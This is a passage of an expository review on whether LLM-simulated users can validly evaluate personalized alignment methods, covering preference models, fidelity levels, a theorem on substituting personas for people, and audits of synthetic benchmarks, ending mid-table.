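# Can simulated users validly test personalized alignment methods?

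## What personalized alignment is and how users are simulated

Personalized alignment adapts a language model's responses to the preferences of individual users. It grew out of the standard way of aligning chat assistants, in which developers ask many people which of two responses is better and train a single model to produce what those people preferred overall. But people disagree about which responses are better, as when one user wants a two-line answer and another wants every step. A personalized alignment method tries to give each user the kind of answer they prefer, either by putting information about the user into the model's prompt or by training on that user's judgements.

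Testing a personalized alignment method requires users, and very often these are language models instructed to act as particular people. They choose between responses, rate them or carry on a conversation. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *PRISM-X* that public research on methods that learn from individual preferences typically tests them on such simulated users. A good score shows that the method suits the simulated users. Whether it would also suit real people depends on how closely the simulation reproduces their disagreements, their inconsistency and the preferences of minorities.

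### Preference data and the pooled model

Most of these methods learn from preference data. Each record contains a prompt *x*, two responses, a person's choice between them, and an identifier *u* for that person. PRISM (2024) is the largest public dataset that links such choices to detailed profiles of the people who made them. In it, 1,500 participants from 75 countries rated model responses across 8,011 conversations.

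Ordinary preference training ignores the identifier. In the classic version, developers fit a reward model, a language model that outputs a score *r(x, y)* for response *y* to prompt *x*. They assume that a person prefers *y₁* to *y₂* with probability σ(*r(x, y₁)* − *r(x, y₂)*), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. They then adjust the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and the assistant learns to write high-scoring responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant itself to make preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones.

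That formula has no term for the user, *u*. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) shows that, as a result, the fitted probability for any pair of responses in the training data is the share of people who chose the first. Suppose seven people in ten always prefer the longer response and three always prefer the shorter. The model learns a 0.7 probability that the longer response is preferred and applies it to everyone. That figure is wrong by 0.3 for each member of the majority and by 0.7 for each member of the minority, and the minority's error grows as the majority does. Treating people as uniform may be reasonable for questions of fact or safety, as the paper notes, but it is not reasonable for style.

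A pooled model learns from everyone's choices together, with no information about who is asking. It is the baseline that personalization has to beat, and it is stronger than it sounds. Different people ask different things, so the model can learn what people who ask a certain kind of question tend to like. Kirk and colleagues point out that this alone may make a pooled model partly personalized.

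### The main families of method

*A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the techniques into training-time, inference-time and user-modelling methods. *POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler description, in which every method turns information about a user into a representation, then generates a response from the prompt and that representation. The families of methods differ mainly in the representation they use.

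Information about the user can go in the prompt as plain text that lists demographic facts, reproduces the user's past choices, or summarizes them. Commercial assistants mostly personalize this way, through custom instructions and stored memories. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) puts a handful of a user's labelled choices in the prompt and trains the model, across many users, to infer from them what that user will like next. Chen and colleagues train a second model to compress such choices into a short written summary. On one of their datasets, the summary took about 50 tokens (word fragments), compared with nearly 3,200 for the raw examples.

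At the other extreme, each user gets their own reward model, trained only on their choices. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) notes that this would be ideal with unlimited data. But data about any one person is limited, and training a separate assistant for every user would take an unrealistic amount of computing. As a compromise, *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) trains one model per preference, such as conciseness or friendliness, and averages the weights of the models that match what a given user wants.

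Learned user embeddings lie between these extremes. An embedding is a list of numbers that training adjusts. Everyone shares one language model, and each user has a small private embedding that sits in front of the prompt like a few extra words. The best-known version is personalized DPO, or P-DPO, from Li and colleagues. For a record in which user *u* preferred *y₁* to *y₂*, define the margin

$$m(u)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_P(y_1\mid x,u)}{\pi_{SFT}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_P(y_2\mid x,u)}{\pi_{SFT}(y_2\mid x)}$$

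where π_P is the personalized model, π_SFT is the same model before preference training, and β controls how far the first may drift from the second. The margin is large when training has raised the probability of the preferred response more than that of the rejected one. P-DPO then minimizes, on average over all records,

$$-\left[\alpha\log\sigma(m(u))+(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(m(u_0))\right]$$

The user-specific term, with *u*, computes the margin using the embedding of the person who made the choice, so each person's choices shape their own embedding. The generic term, with *u₀*, uses the same records but replaces every user identifier with a single placeholder, which amounts to ordinary pooled training. The placeholder's embedding stores what users have in common, and the model uses it for new users with no history. α sets the balance between the two terms. At α = 0 only pooled DPO remains,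 while at α = 1 the placeholder gets no training, so the model has no useful embedding for new users. Li and colleagues used 0.5.

A separate embedding for each user is hard to learn from only a few choices per person. One variant of P-DPO therefore makes each user's embedding a weighted mix of a small shared set, so training only has to find the weights. Some reward models use the same idea. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes a method called PAL that represents each user as a weighted combination of learned prototypes. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) expresses a user's reward as a weighted sum of base rewards and estimates that reward from ten of the user's responses.

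Latent-variable models don't store an entry for each user. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024), an encoder network takes in a few of a person's choices and outputs a probability distribution over a hidden variable *z*. A reward model then scores responses given *z*. A new user only has to answer a few comparisons, and the width of the distribution shows how uncertain the system's estimate of them still is, which helps in selecting the next comparison. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) refines the design by giving *z* more weight when the evidence about a user is stronger.

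### Three jobs for a simulated user

A study can use simulated users to label the training data, talk to the assistant, or judge the result.

Researchers most often use simulated users to label data. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4 one preference at a time, such as for responses an elementary school student could follow, and had it choose the response in each pair that better fit that preference. Singh and colleagues similarly generated more than a million preferences. Both simulated users through persona prompting, in which the prompt includes a description of the person, called a persona, and the model needs no further training.

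*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) simulates users with ten existing reward models instead of personas. Each new user gets a random set of weights, and the weighted sum of the ten scores determines what that user prefers. One parameter of the random draw controls how diverse the population is. A very low value produces users who each copy one of the ten models, while a high value produces users who nearly all agree. *PAFO* (2026) uses the same method to create 100 users with 20 samples each, and adds a second population of 500 users who fall into five types.

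A simulated population can be as simple as two users. For their tests on language, Poddar and colleagues built one user who always picks the more helpful response and another who always picks the more honest one, then dropped the pairs on which the two agreed. A pooled model scored 49.8% on the remaining pairs, and theirs scored 74.8%. The pooled model's score follows from the test's design, because a model that can't distinguish between two equally common users can't do better than chance when they disagree about every pair.

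Holding a conversation is harder, because the simulated user has to write messages. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests 20 language models on 806 tasks in six domains, from health consultation to travel planning. Each simulated user follows a private card that lists needs and habits, which the assistant can learn only from the user's messages. In five of the six domains, every persona starts from the same opening question and first reply, so later differences in the conversation come from the persona or from chance.

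The last job of a simulated user is to judge responses. Chen and colleagues give GPT-4o a user's persona and two responses, and ask it to select the better match. Li and colleagues use a similar method. In one of their experiments, the users were six preference profiles whose choices GPT-4 had labelled, and P-DPO won about 91% of comparisons against a pooled model, with GPT-4 as judge. In another, the training choices came from the real participants of PRISM, and P-DPO won between 62% and 66% of comparisons against a pooled model. This pooled model was a stronger baseline because its prompt also included the participants' profiles, so the difference between the two win rates does not isolate the effect of simulation. GPT-4o judged the second experiment by playing the participants, who never saw the responses.

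One good reason to simulate users is that per-user data is scarce. PRISM averages about five conversations per participant, and Dong and colleagues consider it too small for modelling individuals well. Larger collections scraped from Reddit and Twitter exist, but privacy concerns prevent their release. Another reason is speed, because a developer may compare dozens of versions of a method. Zollo and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard but judge it impractical or even impossible to obtain throughout development. Cost is a smaller obstacle for a single study. Kirk and colleagues paid 530 people £12 an hour for sessions averaging 52 minutes, or roughly £5,500 in fees, though a developer would pay that again for each new version.

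Simulation also gives researchers control that they don't have with human participants. They can give the same task to a simulated patient who volunteers everything and to one who volunteers nothing, while keeping all the medical facts the same. Simulated users can also be useful for development without being lifelike. Zollo and colleagues do not claim to depict human behaviour closely, and they compare their benchmark to ImageNet, an image-recognition test with artificial tasks where progress carried over to real applications.

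Several method papers did include people. Jang and colleagues hired 24 crowdworkers, Singh and colleagues ran a controlled human study, and Shenfeld and colleagues report a 67% win rate over default GPT-4o responses in human evaluations.

### What it means to reproduce people's answers

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) distinguishes three levels of fidelity at which a simulation can match human answers. An invented example shows how much they differ. Four people rate, from 0 to 10, how much they like bullet points, jokes and long replies from an assistant. A perfect simulator predicts all twelve answers exactly. Its predictions are then shuffled so that each person gets those meant for the next person on the list, and Dev, who is last, gets those meant for Ana, who is first.

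| Person | Bullet points | Jokes | Long replies | Shuffled: bullet points | Shuffled: jokes | Shuffled: long replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Ben | 7 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Chloe | 5 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Dev | 3 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Mean | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Item-mean fidelity requires the average prediction for each question to equal the average human answer, the item mean. The shuffled predictions pass, with means of 6, 5 and 4. Distributional fidelity requires the predictions for each question to spread across the scale as the human answers do. The shuffled predictions pass again, because each column contains the same four numbers as before. Individual fidelity requires each simulated user to differ from the item mean as the person it represents does, and the shuffled predictions fail. Ana dislikes long replies less than Ben does, but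 her predicted rating is now Ben's. Across the twelve cells, the correlation between real and predicted differences from the mean is about −0.07.

A low average error does not show that a simulator can tell people apart. The shuffled predictions miss by 3 points on average. A simulator that predicts the item mean for everyone misses by only 2, although it contains no information about any individual. Of the 52 empirical papers applying simulated respondents that Ahn and colleagues reviewed, 35 checked item means and no higher level. Only six compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions, and none of those reported how well the item mean alone would have done.

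The same distinction applies to preference data. When people choose between two responses, the item mean is the share who prefer the first, and a pooled model learns this share. Personalization can therefore add only information about how individuals deviate from it.

### Stable preferences, noise and the self-consistency ceiling

Only the lasting part of a person's departure from the item mean is worth predicting. Ana's 2 for jokes is 3 points below the mean. If she gives a 4 a month later, she is only 1 point below. Together, the two answers suggest a lasting dislike of about 2 points, plus a fluctuation of about 1 point either way from her mood, the wording or a careless click. Ahn and colleagues call the part that repeats stable signal and the part that changes noise. Separating the two requires repeated answers from the same people to the same questions. In the panel where the team had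 such answers, more than half of the variation was stable.

The stable part includes two kinds of difference between people. Some people rate everything high, while others have particular tastes and rate one item high and the next low. Personalization has to work with the particular tastes, because someone who adds two points to every rating still prefers the same response when choosing between two.

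Noise in people's answers limits how accurate any simulator can be, because nobody can predict a careless click. Researchers therefore compare a simulator's accuracy with the self-consistency ceiling, which is how well people reproduce their own judgements. Ahn and colleagues measure this ceiling using answers given a median of about four weeks apart. Kirk and colleagues turn each participant's ratings of four models into a ranking and compare it with the ranking that participant gave directly in the same session. This captures slips and differences between the two formats, but not changes of mind over weeks.

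The ceiling is a reference point and is sometimes a little too low. If someone picks their true favourite of two options nine times in ten, two separate choices by that person agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A simulator that always named the favourite would be right 90% of the time, because its predictions would not have the noise in the person's first choice.

Simulated users who label data by a fixed rule produce perfectly consistent datasets, as Dong and colleagues note. Their paper defines the room for personalization as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the users' own consistency. If a pooled model predicts 70% of choices and people repeat their choices 80% of the time, the room is about ten points. If the pooled model is equally accurate for simulated users, who always repeat their choices, the room is thirty points.

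### Valid for which claim?

A test with simulated users is valid for a claim if the same test with the people the simulated users represent would have supported the same claim. Papers on personalization use such tests to support at least three different claims, and a simulation might be good enough for one but useless for another.

The most modest claim is a ranking, that method A serves users better than method B. Jang and colleagues published win rates from GPT-4 and from crowdworkers, both judging by assigned preferences. GPT-4 put their merged models first, with an average win rate of 55.2%, and a rival method that trained on all combinations of preferences at once third, with 52.5%. The crowdworkers put the rival first, at 58.7%, and the merged models second, at 55.3%. Both sets of judges placed these two methods above the unpersonalized baselines, but they disagreed about which of the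 two was better.

Showing how large a gain is takes more evidence than showing that there is one. Singh and colleagues report that their method won 87% of comparisons with an unpersonalized model when the users were synthetic, and 70% when they were real people. The synthetic figure averages over three kinds of task and the human one covers only open-ended questions, so the 17-point gap doesn't cleanly measure how much the synthetic users exaggerated the gain. Both tests favour the method, but a reader who saw only the synthetic result would expect a much larger gain than the real users got.

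The third claim is about which users benefit. Deng and colleagues present their benchmark as a way to identify which users an assistant serves well and where it needs to adapt. A developer might use such a result to make decisions about actual patients, students or customers, and might conclude that minority users, whose preferences differ systematically from the majority's, are already well served. That conclusion is justified only if the simulated users' preferences match those of the real users they represent, which correct averages over the whole population cannot establish.

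## When a test with simulated users could be valid in principle

The usual way to compare methods on real people is a field experiment, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different users and measures how they respond. These experiments can take months to arrange. Kang (2026), in *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking*, gives a theorem on when LLM personas could replace the people in such a test. The theorem concerns the form of the test rather than the realism of the personas, so it applies to any kind of method, including personalized alignment methods.

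### Kang's theorem

Kang models a test as a repeated exchange in which a method submits *w*, receives a score, and may use that score to choose its next submission. The submission can be a single response or a complete policy that specifies how to reply in any conversation.

An evaluator produces the score in three steps. It draws *L* members at random from a panel, which is a population of people or personas. It then uses an instrument to get each member's judgement of the submission, *w*. For people, the instrument might be a five-point question on a screen. For personas, it is a language model with the persona in its prompt. Finally, the evaluator aggregates the *L* judgements into one result, *o*, often by averaging them. These steps determine *Q*(*o* | *w*), the probability of each result given the submission.

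The theorem has two conditions. Under aggregate-only observation, the method sees *o* and nothing else: no individual judgements, and no information about who was on the panel. Under method-blind evaluation, the result depends only on what the method submitted. For every method and every round *t*,

$$\Pr(o_t \mid w_t,\ \text{all earlier submissions and results}) = Q(o_t \mid w_t)$$

If two methods submit the same response, each possible score must be equally likely for both, whoever built them and whatever they submitted before.

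Kang proves that replacing people with personas is equivalent, from the method's side, to changing the population if and only if both conditions hold. It is like moving a survey from New York to Jakarta, where the questions stay the same and the respondents differ. When the conditions hold, the method chooses a submission using the results so far, the evaluator draws a result from *Q*, and the two steps repeat. Replacing people with personas changes only *Q*, and so does changing the population.

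A small example from Kang shows why the method must not be given individual judgements. Two voters judge each submission, and the result records only whether they disagreed. In one benchmark, each voter approves submission 0 with probability 0.1 and submission 1 with probability 0.4. In another, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6. In both benchmarks, the voters disagree 18% of the time about submission 0 and 48% of the time about submission 1, so a method given only the results can't distinguish the two benchmarks.

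Now suppose the votes leak to the method. It submits 0 first, then submits 1 if the first voter approved and 0 again otherwise. Although the two benchmarks have identical scoring, the leak makes them behave differently. In the second round, the method submits 1 with probability 0.1 in one benchmark and 0.9 in the other, and the chance of disagreement is 21% and 45% respectively.

Method-blind evaluation is easier to achieve in some tests than in others. People who click on an advertisement rarely know which method produced it, but people who give explicit ratings often have some idea, and they rate the same advice differently when it carries an AI label. Kang therefore treats method-blindness as a condition that the benchmark designer has to enforce. The condition covers only information from outside the submission, so a judge model that prefers text written by its own model family can fully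 satisfy it, because that preference depends on the text alone.

### A different population need not agree with the old one

The theorem does not require personas and people to give the same scores, or even to prefer the same method, just as people in New York and Jakarta may want opposite things. A program that scored responses by counting their commas would also meet both conditions and count as another population. Kang concedes that the result can look almost tautological, but defends it as a way to replace the vague question of whether personas match humans with two properties that someone can check.

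Kang also argues that comparing persona scores with human scores could neither confirm nor refute the equivalence, because two populations can disagree. This is true of the equivalence as Kang defines it, but someone who builds a personalized assistant for students wants to know what students would prefer, and so needs persona scores that agree with human scores. A persona panel that meets Kang's conditions is a well-defined benchmark, but meeting them does not make it evidence about any particular group of people.

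Even a well-defined benchmark may be too noisy to use, so Kang works out how many personas a comparison needs. Suppose that two submissions differ by Δ in the average score that the whole persona population would give them, and that individual ratings have standard deviation σ. If the averages of *L* ratings follow a normal distribution, the probability of ranking the two in the wrong order is at most exp(−*L*Δ²/4σ²). Keeping it below δ therefore requires

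$$L \ge \frac{4\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

For a difference of 0.1 on a five-point scale, a standard deviation of 1 and a 5% chance of error, this gives about 1,200 personas per submission. Halving the difference quadruples the number.

Kang applied the calculation to a system that repeatedly rewrites prompts for advertising images and scores each image with 200 personas. Across eight invented campaigns, the number of personas needed to keep the risk of misranking two versions of a prompt below 10% ranged from 46 to 1,303, with an average of 469. The panel of 200 was too small for five of the eight. But adding personas reduces only random error, so if personas prefer B and people prefer A, a larger panel makes the test more likely to favor B.

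### Personalized methods under the two conditions

Some tests of personalization can meet both conditions. Suppose an assistant stores a history for each user, and its developer freezes the whole system before the test. The submission is a policy that produces a response from a user's history and a new prompt. The evaluator draws users from the panel, runs the policy for each one, and returns the average of their ratings. The developer must not look at individual users' ratings and revise the system, because that would break aggregate-only observation. What the method learned before the test must also stay the same when people replace the simulated users. If the developer trained the system on simulated users' choices, replacing those users with people in both training and testing changes the method as well as the panel.

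A method that learns from each user during the test does not meet the conditions. In *LikeBench* (2025), for example, a model talks over several sessions to a simulated user who follows a detailed persona. The model never sees the persona, so it has to work out the user's preferences from the dialogue. That dialogue is individual-level information, which aggregate-only observation rules out. Replacing people with personas would change both what the method learns from and its final score. If simulated users state their preferences more plainly than people do, learning from them will be easier.

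A developer can restore the conditions by submitting the learning procedure itself. The evaluator then runs all the conversations privately and reports one average. Kang's definitions allow this, since a submission can be a complete policy for interaction. This is a sensible way to run a benchmark, but it doesn't make the result more informative about people. Everything the simulated users say in those conversations affects *Q*, and the theorem does not require the *Q* for personas to resemble the *Q* for people.

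### Tastes that the persona does not contain

A test can satisfy Kang's conditions and still be circular. Let *y* be how strongly user *u* prefers the first of the two responses in pair *i*, and split it into four parts:

$$y_{ui} = \mu_i + p_{ui} + s_{ui} + \varepsilon_{ui}$$

Here μ is the item mean, and *p* is the part of the user's deviation from that mean that their persona predicts. Another part, *s*, is equally stable, but the persona does not predict it. For example, a retired teacher may dislike numbered lists for reasons unrelated to the age, occupation and politics in her persona. The rest of the deviation, ε, is noise.

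A persona-prompted simulated user can express μ and *p* but has no information about *s*. It may add random or stereotyped differences, but these will match the real person's unstated tastes only by luck. If the tested method gets the same persona text, it can in principle predict everything that distinguishes this simulated user from the average. A method designed to learn unstated tastes from past choices cannot learn the real person's tastes from this simulated user.

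In Ahn and colleagues' panel with repeated answers, 61.2% of the variance in departures from the item mean was stable and 38.8% was noise. A regression on the records behind the personas predicted 15.35% of the variance. Roughly, then, the persona predicts 15% of the variance, 46% is stable but unstated, and 39% is noise. These shares might be quite different for preferences between chat responses.

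Suppose a simulator expresses the persona part perfectly and adds nothing else. This assumption is generous, since the language model that Ahn and colleagues tested on the same panel captured only 5.28% of the variance. We test three methods. A pooled model predicts the item mean. A persona reader predicts *p* exactly but has no information about *s*. A history learner doesn't use the persona and recovers half of any lasting differences in users' past choices.

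| Method | Variance explained, simulated users | Choices predicted, simulated users | Variance explained, real users | Choices predicted, real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Persona reader | 100% | 100% | 15% | 63% |
| History learner | 50% | 75% | 31% | 69% |

The variance here is the variance of departures from the item mean. The figures for choices assume that preferences are normally distributed and that opinion is evenly split on each pair of responses, so a pooled model can do no better than chance.

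The simulated test correctly shows that both methods beat the pooled model, but it exaggerates both gains. It also ranks the persona reader above the history learner, although the history learner would serve real users better. In the simulation, the history learner gains only by rediscovering facts already in the persona. With real users, its main advantage is learning half of the 46% that no persona records, and the simulation contains nothing equivalent to learn.

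If these assumptions hold, tests with simulated users should favour methods that read the persona over methods that learn from behaviour. The bias would be small if people had few lasting tastes beyond what their personas predict, or if personas included their earlier answers to very similar questions. Checking this prediction requires running the same methods on people and on their simulated counterparts, as Kirk and colleagues did in their experiment with 530 people.

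Hiding the persona from the tested method, as *LikeBench* does, removes only part of the problem. The method can no longer read the persona description, but that description is still the only source of the tastes it has to discover. The method may also succeed by relying on stereotypes. If one language model plays an enthusiastic user and another guesses what enthusiastic users like, the two may agree because they learned the same associations.

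*APM* (Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) blocks this shortcut by randomizing the associations. Each simulated user has an attribute that shows in how they write, such as enthusiasm. A hidden matrix *C* converts attributes into style preferences, and each run of the test draws a new matrix. Enthusiastic writers may want persuasive answers in one run and the opposite in the next, so a method can't rely on general knowledge about enthusiastic people and has to learn the connection from feedback.

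The design also removes one effect of a biased judge. A user's reward for response *y* is a sum of terms *C*ⱼᵢ*a*ᵢ*J*ⱼ(*y*), where *a*ᵢ is the user's value on attribute *i* and *J*ⱼ(*y*) is how strongly the judge finds style *j* in the response. The entries of *C* average zero. If a system ignores the user's history, its responses are independent of *C*, so

$$\mathbb{E}[C_{ji}\,a_i\,J_j(y)] = \mathbb{E}[C_{ji}]\;\mathbb{E}[a_i\,J_j(y)] = 0$$

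An unpersonalized system therefore has an expected reward of zero however biased the judge is, so a method that reliably scores above zero must have used the history. In experiments by Spohn and colleagues, the most reliable method used a classifier to guess a user's main preference and told the model to follow it. On the larger of two models, users for whom this method did better than the unpersonalized version outnumbered those for whom it did worse by 1.79 to 1. A method that turned the history into a learned prompt embedding showed no significant improvement.

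Zollo and colleagues' simulated users are random mixtures of reward models, so they have no persona to read and also avoid the persona shortcut. Both designs can show whether a method can learn an unstated taste, but not how much it would gain from people's actual tastes, because the simulated tastes are artificial.

### Ranking methods and measuring gains

A simulator might be wrong about the size of every gain and still identify the better method. Balog and Zhai (2025), in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, argue that a simulation does not have to be perfect to be useful. They point to search engine evaluation, where nearly all test collections lack relevance judgements for some documents, yet these gaps tend to have little effect on how systems compare with one another. Their book, *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023), says that a major criterion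 for a simulator used in evaluation is whether it helps identify the most effective system. Dong and colleagues cite Balog and Zhai's argument in support of synthetic benchmarks for personalization.

Ranking systems correctly is a weaker requirement than measuring their performance correctly. *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access* (Bernard and Balog, 2024) defines both formally. A simulator ranks two systems correctly if the one that scores higher with real users also scores higher with simulated users. It measures a system correctly if the system's scores with real and simulated users differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. In the paper's example, two systems score 0.1 and 0.2 with real users. One simulator gives them 0.05 and 0.8, and another gives them 0.15 and 0.25. Both simulators rank the systems correctly, but only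 the second gives a reasonable estimate of how much better the winner is.

What ranking requires becomes clear from writing each simulated score as the real score plus an error, *e*. The simulated difference between methods A and B is then

$$M(A,U^*)-M(B,U^*) = [M(A,U)-M(B,U)] + [e_A-e_B]$$

An error that affects both methods equally cancels out when they are compared. Suppose method A's true score is 60 and method B's is 55. A simulator that adds 20 points to both still ranks them correctly. One that adds 2 points to A and 8 to B is much more accurate, but it ranks B first, 63 to 62. So the errors can be large, as long as they don't favour the worse method by as much as the real difference between the two.

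In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) explain the same problem for social science, where researchers use simulated participants to estimate the effect of some variable. Even small errors can badly distort the estimate if they are correlated with that variable. The paper cites a demonstration in which labels that were 90% accurate biased an estimate by roughly 30%, and 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. In a comparison of personalization methods, the variable is which method produced the response.

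There is good evidence that simulators can rank search systems. In *AutoSim*, Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026) had a simulated user judge the passages that twelve search systems retrieved, then compared the resulting ranking of the systems with one based on human relevance judgements. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. τ was 0.66 on one year's test collection and 0.91 on each of the next two. Agreement was lower among the six most similar systems, with a τ of 0.33 in the first year and 0.87 in the second.

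The simulator was much worse at measuring absolute quality. When it wrote its own search queries for the second year's tasks, the results scored 0.15 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.02 for queries from real users. On tasks where the real query had returned nothing relevant, the simulated query returned something relevant 57% of the time. A developer who relied on the absolute score might release a system that fails most of its users.

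The success at ranking probably doesn't carry over to personalization. The simulator in Zerhoudi and colleagues' study ranked systems about as well without a persona (τ of 0.79) as with one (0.72), because people largely agree about whether a passage answers a question. Knowing the average judgement is nearly enough for that task. But personalization depends on how individuals differ from the average, which a simulator can miss even when it gets average effects right. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports a case where changing a question's framing had a standardized effect of 0.76 on people and 0.94 on simulated versions of them. Yet the correlation between each person's difference from the average and that of their simulated version was 0.003. Across twelve such comparisons, the median correlation was 0.028.

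Errors can also favour particular methods. In the numerical example above, simulation adds 85 percentage points to the persona reader's explained variance and about 19 to the history learner's, while the real difference between them is about 15 points. Spohn and colleagues found another such error when they told a model to act as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about them. A judge model rated the result 1.78 for personalization, against 0.81 for a generic baseline, so a benchmark with that judge would reward methods for sounding personal.

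A judge may also be unable to recognize real personalization. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) describes a study of personalized tools for researching scientific literature. Four judge models received information about each user, including the user's papers and past actions in the tool, but they predicted what would satisfy that user no better than a rule that always gives the more common answer. Judges like these could still detect that one method produces better writing in general, but not that it suits a particular user better.

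Errors are therefore most likely to cancel when the methods being compared use the same information in similar ways, such as two formats for putting the same user history into a prompt. They are least likely to cancel when one method reads the persona and the other learns from choices. Researchers can use a sample of human ratings for each method to estimate how much the errors differ and correct the simulated scores.

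## Audits of benchmarks built on synthetic users

Personalization can help only to the extent that users differ, and the designers of a synthetic benchmark decide how much its users differ. Three of the best-known benchmarks, P-SOUPS, PersonalLLM and PERSONA, construct users in very different ways. An audit of two of them shows that the apparent benefit of personalization depends strongly on these design choices.

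### How three benchmarks make their users

P-SOUPS, the dataset Jang and colleagues built for *Personalized Soups*, has three dimensions with two opposed preferences each. The expertise preferences are for answers that an elementary school student could understand or answers that only a PhD student in the field could. The informativeness preferences are for concise answers or ones that leave out no background, and the style preferences are for friendly, funny answers or unfriendly ones. A language model instructed with these preferences wrote pairs of responses to about 10,000 prompts, and GPT-4 labelled the pairs. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that real people may not fit predefined preferences and may change their minds.

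To build PersonalLLM, Zollo and colleagues collected 10,402 open-ended prompts and had eight strong models answer each one, so that the answers would all be good and a choice between them would reflect taste more than quality. Each simulated user is a weighted combination of ten reward models. The weights are drawn at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that add up to 1. Its parameter α controls how much the users differ, so whoever runs the test also chooses how much a personalized method could gain. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) still use the benchmark in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, where they test their method at α values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, alongside two datasets with human labels.

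Zollo and colleagues compared their simulated population with people on OpinionQA, a set of opinion-poll questions. They scored how closely the two distributions of answers matched, from 0 to 1. The simulated users scored 0.839 against the US population, higher than any language model in the original OpinionQA study. But the score does not separate good simulations from crude ones very sharply. For each of 16 demographic groups in the paper's main comparison, ada, an early OpenAI model, scored at most 0.034 below the simulated users. The check also covers only the overall distribution of answers. No simulated user represents a particular respondent, so their answers cannot be compared person by person.

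*PERSONA* comes closest to simulating a population of recognizable people. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) began with records of real people from a US census survey and added personality scores, values and quirks. They had GPT-4 fill in open-ended details such as lifestyle, then dropped the roughly 8.5% of profiles that GPT-4 found inconsistent, leaving 1,586 personas. They took 8,011 prompts from PRISM and used GPT-4 to remove questions unlikely to divide opinion, leaving 3,868.

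Castricato and colleagues built a dataset of 317,200 preference pairs, 200 for each persona. For each pair, GPT-4 wrote a generic answer to a prompt without seeing the persona, then rewrote it to reflect the persona's values. The researchers recorded the rewrite as the preferred response. When GPT-4 later played the personas and compared the two answers, it chose the rewrite 96% of the time.

Because the preferred response is always a rewrite and the rejected one is always generic, a pooled model could predict the labels by learning to recognize rewrites, without learning anything about the user. Pairing one persona's rewrite with another's would remove this shortcut.

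Castricato and colleagues also assigned the dataset's prompts to personas at random, so that a model could not just associate certain topics with certain groups. But random assignment also weakens the pooled baseline by removing the clues it would normally get from the questions users choose to ask.

Castricato and colleagues also built a test in which a model writes an answer and a judge model, given a persona, decides whether the answer needs revising to suit that persona. Models given no information about the persona passed about 5% of the time. In the main version, the tested model receives the same persona as the judge, which is ideal for a method that reads personas.

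### What human judges checked in PERSONA

Castricato and colleagues recruited 80 people to check how well language models role-play personas. Each person chose answers to ten questions while imitating one of 20 assigned personas. Four people imitated each persona, and the researchers used the majority answer of three of them as the human answer. They then measured how often language models playing the same personas gave that answer.

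They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. If two answers are equally common, chance agreement is 50%, and a kappa of 0.7 means the model's answer matches the human answer 85% of the time. GPT-4's kappas were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large agreed with the human answers more closely than GPT-4 did, although GPT-4 had produced the dataset.

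The result shows that GPT-4 and human readers draw similar conclusions from a written description. This is useful evidence, because a simulator has to interpret its persona correctly. But the 80 participants were not giving their own preferences. If a persona describes a 73-year-old Filipino man who is very open to new experiences, the check compares GPT-4's guess about what he would like with other people's guesses. Both may rely on the same stereotype, and neither has information about tastes that the description omits.

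Taking the majority answer also removes the differences between people who imitated the same persona. Those differences would have shown how much the description leaves to individual taste. Castricato and colleagues warn that the simulated feedback may not perfectly reflect real human preferences.

### An audit of three datasets

Dong and colleagues compared P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM with TL;DR, a dataset in which human annotators chose between two summaries of a Reddit post. In their versions, P-SOUPS has six users, one for each preference, and PersonalLLM has eight, each a pretrained reward model. For TL;DR, they kept the five annotators who labelled the most pairs.

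The audit measures disagreement by both the share of pairs on which any user differs from the others and the share on which at least 30% of users oppose the majority. It also measures how often each user agrees with the majority vote, and counts anyone below 50% as a minority user. Dong and colleagues then trained reward models on each dataset, and the table gives their results with the most training data. The "personalized model" is a shared reward model with a learned embedding for each user, the approach that Li and colleagues introduced.

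| | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6 preferences | 8 reward models | 5 people |
| Pairs with any disagreement | 100% | 87% | 49% |
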